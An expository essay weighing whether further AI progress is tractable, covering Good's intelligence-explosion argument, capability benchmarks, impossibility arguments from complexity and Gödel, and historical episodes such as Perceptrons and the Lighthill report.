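# Whether Improving Machine Intelligence Is Tractable, and How to Judge Claims That It Is Not

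## What it means for improving machine intelligence to be tractable

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do what otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text, playing chess or writing a program. Researchers have worked on such machines since the 1950s, and some of the newest systems help develop their own successors. People disagree about how much further AI can improve. Some critics have published what they take to be proofs that machines cannot reach human-level ability. Others hold that engineers cannot build a mind. Some economists accept that machines will get better but expect each improvement to cost more than the last.

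These critics could all say that improving machine intelligence is intractable and mean different things by it. A problem is tractable when somebody can solve it with the resources they have. This definition leaves open which kinds of resources matter and what counts as solving the problem.

### Training, inference and computing power

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the network on examples or practice tasks and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to bring the outputs closer to what the developers want. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both training and inference use computing power, or compute, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. A large training run might take 10^25 operations. One chip performing a thousand trillion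 operations a second would need more than 300 years to complete it, so companies run thousands of chips in parallel.

Developers can raise capability by using more training compute or by finding better algorithms, which get the same result with fewer operations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. According to the paper, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

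### Possible, feasible, worth paying for

A task is possible in principle if some machine with unlimited time and memory could do it. Feasibility is a stricter standard. Researchers in complexity theory, the part of computer science that deals with feasibility, study how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Under polynomial growth, the number of steps rises as a fixed power of n. If a method takes n³ steps, for example, doubling n multiplies the steps by eight. Under exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, adding just one to n doubles the steps. Theorists generally count polynomial methods as feasible and exponential ones as infeasible.

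A problem can be solvable in principle even if the known method takes too long to be useful. For example, a courier who wants the shortest round trip through 20 towns could find it by checking every route. There are about 6 × 10^16 routes, so a computer that checks a billion a second would need about two years. For 30 towns, the same computer would need roughly ten thousand times the age of the universe.

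The courier's problem is also NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and nobody knows a method that solves all cases of one in polynomial time. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, the hardest input of a given size, so a problem that complexity theorists call intractable may still have methods that work well on the inputs people actually have. Delivery firms plan good routes every day, and specialists have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of points by methods much cleverer than listing every tour.

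Whether research is worth paying for depends on its returns, and the answer can change without any new theorem. After a 700-fold fall in the computation required, a training project that was too expensive in 2019 may be cheap in 2026. Economists describe returns with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity of discoveries with respect to the number of researchers is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises discoveries by about 41 percent, since 2 to the power 0.5 is about 1.41.

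A ban, a war or a loss of interest could also halt progress, but none of these would show that the work was intractable. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls them "defeaters", which stop people or machines from using a capacity they have.

### Improvement, human-level ability and acceleration

A claim that improving machine intelligence is intractable could deny any of three things. The least ambitious is further improvement, meaning that the next system will do better than the last. A more ambitious one is human-level ability. Chalmers defines this as the level of the average human, and has separate labels for a machine that beats the most intelligent human and for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The third is self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI systems being enough to speed up progress in AI without any growth in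 human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

Critics of runaway growth often concede that machines could reach human-level ability. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argued against an exponential runaway but wrote that he was not predicting that AI would fall short of superhuman intelligence. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the runaway growth that is supposed to follow. AI researchers also seem to treat the two questions separately. In a survey cited by *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, their median estimate was a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that outdo people at every task).

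Improvement without end does not guarantee human-level ability either. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) quotes, and responds to, Walsh's observation that a system might improve itself infinitely often and still gain only a bounded amount. Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points on some scale, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on. The total gain never passes 20 points, so a system that starts 30 points below human level would never reach it, even if it kept improving forever.

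AI progress could accelerate and still stop short of human-level ability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) considers what would happen if effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grew without limit. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord thinks performance on other tasks might level off no matter how much effective compute developers had.

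### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The best-known case for acceleration dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He put it in a few sentences. With the steps numbered and the missing one filled in, it runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
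2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than people can, and therefore a better machine than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so can each successor.
5. (Unstated.) The returns do not shrink too fast: each round brings enough improvement, soon enough, for the gains to build on one another.
6. So there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

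Chalmers supplies the reasoning for the second half of step 3, which may seem unsupported. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than their best, and therefore better than itself. On step 4, Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, though Ord reads this repetition as implicit in the famous passage.

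Walsh's favourite objection, as Yampolskiy quotes it, is that being intelligent at a task differs from being able to improve one's intelligence at that task. This is a fair point against anyone who infers research ability from high scores on other work. It is weaker against Good, who defined his machine as better than people at every intellectual activity, including design. Against his definition, the objection becomes a doubt about whether anyone will build such a machine, which is step 1.

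Step 5 is weaker because the first four steps yield a sequence of ever better machines but put no lower limit on the size of the gains. Machines with intelligence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on would satisfy all four steps and never reach 2. Yampolskiy reports that Chalmers filled this gap with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. This is an empirical claim about research and does not follow from Good's definitions. Thorstad builds his case on the weakness of such growth assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues respond directly to Good's "unquestionably", arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) identifies diminishing returns as the obstacle that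 any software-driven explosion must overcome. In the simplest models, this requires a one percent improvement in technology to raise the flow of further improvements by more than one percent.

How much step 5 has to achieve depends on what counts as an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues use the word only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chalmers requires only that Good's mechanism take machines far past human intelligence, which is a much weaker requirement.

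### How researchers measure capability

Determining whether returns are shrinking requires measuring them. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near the top.

The research organisation Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They suppose that

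score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b a slope particular to the benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores about 73 percent. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the observed results, in their case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

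The data do not determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a common factor and dividing the slopes by it. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, as Celsius did for temperature. Ho and colleagues gave a benchmark called WinoGrande difficulty 0 and slope 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capability, the published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to conclude that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the relative sizes of gaps between models are the same on both scales, so o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on either one.

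Even those gaps depend on the assumed curve and the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight. They also acknowledge that a single number does not show specialisation, since Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell below them on one that involves images. The order of the models is better supported. *Messier* (2026), a separate collection of benchmark results, gives a ranking of 74 models that has a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's ranking, where 1 would mean identical order.

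METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures models in a unit that people already understand, the time a task takes a skilled human. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR obtains it. METR times engineers on 228 software tasks, typically with about four attempts per task, and averages the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks, it had no valid timing and used an expert's figure. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to human time, and the horizon is the time at which that curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes.

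Equal steps in human time need not be equal steps in difficulty for a machine. When Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. They question what a given jump means, but do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

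### Why "slowing" depends on the unit

Chess shows how the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Players measure strength by Elo rating, which Ord points out is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Ord finds it unclear which description is better.

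The unit can even decide whether progress is speeding up. Suppose a program starts level with some fixed opponent, gains 100 Elo points in its first year and 80 in its second. Leaving draws aside:

| | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.00 to 1 | 50% |
| After one year | 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| After two years | 180 | 2.82 to 1 | 74% |

Measured on the same games, progress slowed in Elo and in the share of games won but accelerated in odds, where the gain rose from 0.78 to 1.04.

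The two AI measures differ in much the same way. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The best models' scores rose in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, which by their conversion multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year. Whether growth is "accelerating" also depends on how it is measured. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, the amount added, from relative growth, the percentage added. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, and it can be slow. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

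A measure can also grow to infinity without a dramatic change in the machine. If a machine errs once in 100 steps, then once in 1,000, then once in 10,000, its average run between errors grows tenfold each time, but its reliability per step rises only from 99 percent to 99.99 percent. Ord thinks the METR time horizon is somewhat like that average run. A machine with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality.

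Some conclusions hold whatever unit is used. The ranking of models stays the same under any change of scale that preserves their order, and Ord shows that if a quantity grows past every bound by some date, so does its logarithm. Algorithmic efficiency also has a natural unit, the number of operations needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Several recent models of AI progress track efficiency for this reason. Ord notes the drawback that these models describe an explosion of cheap machine labour but leave intelligence itself out of their equations.

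## Whether minds can be engineered at all

Some critics hold that people cannot engineer minds, so no amount of work will give a machine human-level ability. If they are right, faster computers and more AI researchers would make little difference. Two arguments for this view appeal to mathematics, one based on the complexity of the brain and the other on a theorem about the limits of formal proof.

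### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. Landgrebe founded a German AI company and Smith is a philosopher, and both are optimistic about narrower AI products. They count a machine as an AGI if its intelligence equals or exceeds that of people, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. Slightly simplified, their case runs:

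1. An AGI needs technology with an intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to build such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and nervous system) in software.
3. Emulating a system in software takes a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
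6. So nobody can emulate it, and AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and their argument does not rely on a soul. They deny only that anyone can use those laws to predict what the brain will do. They think faster processors and more memory would not help. They extend the conclusion to animals, and think that no machine will reach the general abilities of a crow.

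Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends mostly on the term "complex system", which they define by seven properties. The philosopher Simon (2024) lists them in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. A complex system changes its parts and boundaries over time. It draws energy from outside, so it does not settle into equilibrium. Its elements interact differently depending on their kind, several physical forces act on it at once, and its relation to its surroundings keeps shifting. Averages over its possible states do not predict its path. It is also chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones later. These properties make such a system hard to model with equations, and also with machine learning, because a network trained on the system's past behaviour may have learned from a sample that no longer represents it.

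According to its publisher, the second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument. It adds a chapter on the status of physics.

### What kind of impossibility

Something can be impossible because today's technology is inadequate, because it would break a law of physics, or because of mathematics alone. Landgrebe and Smith mainly mean mathematical impossibility. One of their examples is the halting problem, the task of writing a program that can tell, for any program and any input, whether that program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such checker exists. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program whatever it answered.

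In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, objects that the book contains no such proof. He thinks the book shows at most that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully, yet concludes that nobody ever could. The book does address the possibility that somebody might invent new mathematics. It argues that such a discovery would have to go further than calculus did, and that the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg would have to have been wrong to rule it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and adds that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

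Landgrebe and Smith have since replied to Rapaport that the limit lies in human mathematical skills, which can capture only regularities and almost certainly have a biological basis. This seems to concede Rapaport's point, because a biological limit on human mathematicians applies only to humans, whereas the halting problem is unsolvable for anyone.

Their other example of mathematical impossibility is the lack of an exact general solution for the motion of several bodies under gravity, but engineers seldom need one. As Simon mentions, approximation was good enough for NASA to hit an asteroid 160 metres across and 7 million miles away, and to change its course. Simon accepts that the weather and the stock market are much harder, and that some questions about complex systems are provably undecidable. He therefore grants, for the sake of argument, that people cannot model some complex systems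 well enough to engineer or emulate them.

### Modelling a brain and matching what it does

Even if the brain is one of those systems, the conclusion that machines cannot match people still depends on the premise that emulating the brain is the only way to do so. This looks like the weakest of the five premises. Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of AGI sets a standard of performance, so a machine that copes with the world as well as people do would meet it, however the machine worked internally.

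Rapaport distinguishes simulation, which produces the same outputs from the same inputs, from emulation, which also reproduces the steps in between. For instance, two programs can sort the same list by different methods. Many AI researchers, perhaps most, want only simulation. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that people cannot get to the moon because no ladder is long enough.

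Machines have already matched people at some narrow tasks without emulating them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, outplayed people without a model of any player's brain. Landgrebe and Smith call it a stunning achievement, but reply that the method works only in confined settings with fixed rules. That limit is fair, but AlphaGo still disproves the general principle that a machine must emulate people to outdo them, so they need a separate argument for open-ended tasks.

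Engineers also do not always need a predictive model of what they build. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a tyre, and that a scheme for testing a machine need not be mathematical. Developers similarly judge neural networks during training by whether their outputs are good enough, usually without a theory of how the finished network works.

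Conversation is a harder test, and Landgrebe and Smith chose it themselves. In passages that Rapaport quotes, they treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They also say that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport, writing in July 2023, thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond in that way, though he agreed that it did not understand what it produced. Landgrebe and Smith reply that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the universe, so no training data can cover them. But people also hear only a tiny fraction of those conversations, and they still respond appropriately. Landgrebe and Smith add that ChatGPT's output merely resembles that of a human mind. This may be true, but it shifts the question from what machines can do to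 whether they understand, and I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on what they can do.

Rapaport also accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding a flawless copy of the mind, quoting their statement that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that is to replace people in complex tasks. He sees no reason to hold machines to this standard when human drivers crash and human listeners miss puns. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they require perfection, and say that nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness. Their formal definition of an adequate model, which Simon quotes, allows errors that are irrelevant to the model's purpose. They therefore have to show that every possible model errs in ways that matter for intelligent behaviour. Pointing to chaos in the brain is not enough to show this, because people mostly cope with chaotic systems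 they cannot predict. Simon gives the example of people who pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella because they cannot predict the rain a month ahead.

Simon's most useful point is that we may be able to model a kind of thing without being able to predict a particular instance of it. Forecasters cannot tell far ahead which houses a given hurricane will hit, but they can produce a model hurricane that behaves like a typical one. Likewise, a programmer who cannot predict what a particular person will choose might still build something with the general abilities that people share. Artificial networks are unpredictable in the same way to anybody who lacks their exact settings, so this kind of unpredictability does not set brains apart. Simon seems right that Landgrebe and Smith have not ruled out human-level intelligence in a computer, though he does not claim to have shown that it is possible.

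### Gödel's theorem

The other argument concerns proof. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so explicit that a computer could apply them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system F strong enough for arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, F could also prove that it had done so. That would contradict G, making F inconsistent. Since F is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true.

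J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's incompleteness theorem refutes mechanism, the view that minds are machines. Any theorem-proving machine corresponds to some formal system F. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that F's Gödel sentence, G, is true, but the machine cannot prove it. Lucas concluded that the person is not that machine or, by the same reasoning, any other.

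The physicist Roger Penrose later gave a variant, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning powers. She knows that she is sound, meaning that she proves only truths. F is therefore sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F. She can then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove this sentence, which contradicts the supposition that F captures all her reasoning powers.

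The usual reply, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent. A machine running F can prove that too. To assert G itself, a person must know that F is consistent, and it is doubtful that anyone could know this about a system complicated enough to equal a human mind. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

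Penrose's variant has the same weakness, since it relies on the mathematician knowing that she is sound. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025), which restates the argument, explicitly assumes that the human never endorses a false statement of the relevant kind, or is at least entitled to trust the soundness of the system in question. Mechanists object that people do make mistakes.

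McCarthy, in *Normativity and Mechanism*, writes that Putnam's reply is "widely taken to be decisive", and largely agrees. The philosopher Raatikainen counts Gödel and Turing among those who rejected conclusions like Lucas's. Among the dissenters, Wright (1995) holds in *Intuitionists Are Not (Turing) Machines* that an intuitionist, who ties mathematical truth to having a proof, may be able to answer Putnam directly.

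Even if Lucas were right, it is unclear how much would follow for AI. Simon notes that people might see some truths by non-computable means and still deal with the rest of the world by computation. Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove, but a machine that failed to prove its own Gödel sentence could still be better than any person at chemistry, or at designing machines. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey dozens of impossibility results, including Gödel's, and assume throughout that intelligent behaviour is computable.

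### Brains, evolution and the selection effect

The opposing argument starts from the human brain, which weighs less than 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. Its existence shows that ordinary matter can be arranged to have human-level intelligence, using little power and no rare materials.

This does not refute Landgrebe and Smith outright, because they agree that the brain is physical, and a physical process might do something that no program can reproduce, as Penrose suspects the brain does. But because brains exist, a critic has to do more than say that intelligence is mysterious or very complicated. The critic has to name something that brains do and that computers cannot do even approximately. Critics who appeal to chaos or Gödel's theorem have not done so.

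The evolution of human intelligence may be weaker evidence than it seems that engineers can build minds. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, report that several authors have argued from evolution as follows. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or aim, so engineers, who can plan, keep notes and copy good designs, should find the task easier. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this argument overlooks a selection effect. Observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, no matter how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve.

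In a universe with 10^20 Earth-like planets, intelligence would arise on 10^17 of them if it evolves on one planet in a thousand, and on about a hundred if it evolves on one in 10^18. Intelligence is far harder to evolve in the second case, but in both cases anyone who examines their own planet's history finds that it evolved there, because nobody lives on the planets where it didn't. On this reasoning, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is no evidence about which case is the real one.

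Philosophers disagree about whether to reason like this. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should regard themselves as a random pick from the observers who actually exist, which gives the two hypotheses even odds. The rival self-indication assumption also gives a hypothesis more weight the more observers it implies, and here it would favour easy evolution by 10^15 to one. Critics object that the same rule would let philosophers determine the size of the universe without astronomical evidence.

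The selection effect weakens only the inference that intelligence must be easy to find. It doesn't affect the claim that human-level intelligence is physically possible, since a single success is enough to show that.

### What other clever animals add

The selection effect distorts the evidence from octopuses, crows and elephants much less than the evidence from human evolution. People can ask the question only because their own ancestors became intelligent, but they could have asked it whether or not crows did. Shulman argues in a set of slides that these animals' intelligence was relatively easy to evolve from a flatworm-like common ancestor. If it had required extraordinary luck, it probably would not have evolved in several separate lineages.

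Shulman sees three ways to read this. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. Or the path from a chimpanzee or a crow to a person may include a very improbable step. Or the flatworm-like ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain design that few planets ever produce.

Engineers can study existing brains rather than wait for one to evolve, so a lucky ancestral design would be less of a problem for them than a rare evolutionary step just below human level. Convergent evolution does not rule out such a step, because only one surviving lineage has reached human-level intelligence. The evidence from convergent evolution is therefore good up to about the level of a crow and weak above it. But crow-level ability is more than Landgrebe and Smith think a machine can have.

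### What an existence proof leaves open

The brain shows that a system with human abilities can run on little energy. It can also be trained in fairly little time, since a person learns most trades within 20 or 30 years. But the brain does not show how much effort it takes to find a design that works, and practical tractability depends on this.

One way to estimate the computing power needed to engineer a mind is to estimate how much it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. According to an entry on LessWrong, an online forum, Shulman and Bostrom argued that matching the computation in the whole evolution of intelligence would take more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. If each doubling takes two years, a century multiplies computing power by about 10^15.

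Engineers might need far less than this estimate. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and intelligence was at most a means to them. Engineers can select for intelligence directly and start from designs that already work. But the estimate could also be much too low, because it covers only the one planet where evolution is known to have produced intelligence. If intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^18, a blind simulation of evolution would need about 10^18 full runs, on average, to produce it once. The existence of human brains is compatible with the true figure being far below the estimate or far above it.

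## What computational complexity does and does not rule out

The human brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible, but not that a machine could go much further. Some critics think it couldn't, because brains and computers both face problems whose difficulty grows very fast with size. Their evidence comes from complexity theory, so it concerns tractability in the mathematical sense, and the dispute is about how much of it applies to tractability in practice.

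### The argument from NP-hardness

An AI system working on its own improvement would soon run into NP-hard problems. Laying out circuits on a chip involves versions of the travelling salesman problem, which is finding the shortest round trip through a set of places. Deciding which values a processor should keep in its few fastest memory slots is a form of graph colouring, which is colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding the best settings for a neural network is also NP-hard.

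Almost all specialists believe that no polynomial-time method for such problems exists (P ≠ NP), though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no amount of cleverness will produce one. If the best possible method takes twice as long for every element added to the problem, an AI with a thousand times its makers' computing power could handle problems only about ten elements larger than theirs, and self-improvement should soon stall. The investment firm Pebblebed argues more generally in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025) that hard problems will limit a superintelligence just as they limit people.

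Ramez Naam, whom Gwern Branwen quotes in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, applied similar reasoning to the design of minds. Suppose that the effort needed to build a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and that a designer of intelligence 1 can build a machine of intelligence 2. If each machine's effort is proportional to its intelligence, its successors reach 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and the series never passes 4. Branwen objects that every machine in this model has the same fixed amount of computation, when a capable one could acquire more. Even under the model, the later machines would be nearly four times as intelligent as their first designers. The square law is also only an assumption about research productivity, and no theorem about NP can confirm it.

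### The travelling salesman in practice

The more general argument assumes that the tasks that matter are NP-hard and that NP-hard tasks can be solved only at small sizes. It also assumes that solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly larger rewards, and that those rewards do not build up over time. Branwen disputes all four assumptions, and the travelling salesman problem is a good test of the first two.

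The Held–Karp algorithm, an exact method from 1962, finds the shortest route through n towns faster than checking every route, in roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need 16 minutes for 30 towns, 20 days for 40 and about 90 years for 50. Doubling the computing power adds about one town, and multiplying it by a million only raises the number of towns it can handle in 20 days from 40 to 58.

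Yet in 1949 the mathematician Julia Robinson was already describing the challenge as one of finding the best route through, say, 50 towns. William Cook of the University of Waterloo, who quotes her in *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem*, complains that the popular view of the problem as hopeless skips nearly 70 years of mathematics. Specialists have now solved cases of up to 85,900 points exactly. For larger cases they settle for tours that are provably close to the shortest:

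| Points to visit | Most by which the tour can exceed the shortest |
|---|---|
| 1,904,711 towns | 0.0474% |
| 2,079,471 stars | 0.00074% |
| 265,637,087 stars | 0.023% |
| 1,331,906,450 stars | 0.38% |

The figure for towns comes from Branwen, and the figures for stars come from the University of Waterloo's *2,079,471 stars* and two pages by Applegate, Cook and Helsgaun, including *1,331,906,450 Stars*.

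The programs that find these tours start with a rough one, change a few links at a time and keep the changes that shorten it. A second program solves a version of the problem with looser rules, such as allowing half a link. The best answer to that version cannot be longer than the shortest real tour, so it gives a floor for judging the result even when the shortest tour is unknown. For the two million stars, the gap between tour and floor is proportionally comparable to half a city block on a drive from New York to Los Angeles.

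Programs have also handled large instances of other NP-hard problems. Branwen cites a planning program that handled a logical puzzle with more than a million variables and 108 million conditions. But some NP-hard problems are harder than others. In the worst case, graph colouring is hard even to approximate, and so is the travelling salesman problem when the distances can be arbitrary numbers rather than distances in real space. Critics would have a better argument if they showed that AI development runs into cases like these. Memory allocation doesn't seem to be one, since compilers routinely do it with quick rules of thumb.

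Circuit layout gives the critics some support, though for a different reason. The University of Waterloo's *TSP Test Data* includes 102 travelling salesman problems taken from chip designs, the largest with 744,710 points. According to the log for that problem, *LRB744710*, the best known tour has become only 0.06 percent shorter since 2002. Nobody has proved how close that tour is to the shortest, but existing methods are already so good that a more intelligent optimiser would probably gain little by improving it and would do better to design a different chip.

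### Speed, detours and small advantages

Branwen emphasizes that complexity classes leave out constant factors, so two machines can face the same growth in running time while one runs a thousand times faster. This is a weak reply for exact search, where a thousandfold speed-up lets a machine add only about ten towns to a travelling-salesman problem. It is much stronger for approximate methods whose running time grows slowly. Branwen also quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who notes that P ≠ NP would limit brains as much as computers. To outdo people, machines would need only imperfect methods that are better than people's.

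Engineers can also avoid a hard problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car can use laser sensors that no human driver has. Naam's examples of hard problems included protein folding, which can be exponentially difficult to calculate. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the shapes of many proteins by learning from known structures instead of simulating the physics.

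The remaining links concern rewards. In competition, a small advantage can decide nearly every contest if it recurs often enough. Branwen's example is the chess program Komodo, whose 2016 rating was 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. That gap implies a score of about 94 percent per game and victory in about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Komodo's advantage per game is large, but small advantages also add up over longer matches. Ignoring draws, a player who wins 55 percent of games wins 59 percent of five-game matches and more than 99.9 percent of 1,001-game matches.

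This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that slightly better machines would have only slight effects on the world. It gives less support to Good's intelligence explosion, because a research programme can outperform every rival even if each improvement is harder to make than the last.

### Perceptrons

AI researchers have had to interpret results of this kind several times already. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simplest neural networks. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers yes if the total is above zero. Minsky and Papert showed that it cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b, the four cases require:

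- neither input on: b < 0
- only the first on: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second on: w₂ + b > 0
- both on: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the middle two lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is larger and therefore also above zero, which contradicts the last line.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to networks with a single layer. Adding a second layer removes the difficulty. One hidden node detects "at least one input on", another detects "both on", and the output node subtracts the second from the first. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) warns against reading the theorem as a proof that multilayer networks are impossible, but counts the book's reception among the causes of the first "AI winter", a loss of funding and confidence in the 1970s. Researchers lacked a good way to train the hidden layer until 1986, when back-propagation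 gave them a way to work out how much each weight contributed to an error. Mathematicians later proved that a network with one hidden layer, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy.

### Lighthill's combinatorial explosion

The AI winter also followed *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a report by James Lighthill, an authority on fluid dynamics. The computer scientist John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* explains that the main funder of British university science wanted help deciding which AI projects to support. Lighthill offered a lay person's view, based on two months of reading and talking to researchers.

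Lighthill's main objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If each position in a game allows b moves and the game lasts d moves, there are bᵈ possible games. With 35 moves per position and 80 moves per game, chess has about 10¹²³. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, still leaves more than 10⁶¹ to examine in the best case. According to the *Lighthill report* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, Lighthill found that chess programs were no better than human amateurs and that general search methods were impractical without detailed rules of thumb for each problem. He expected that within 25 years researchers would abandon the branch of AI that included robots.

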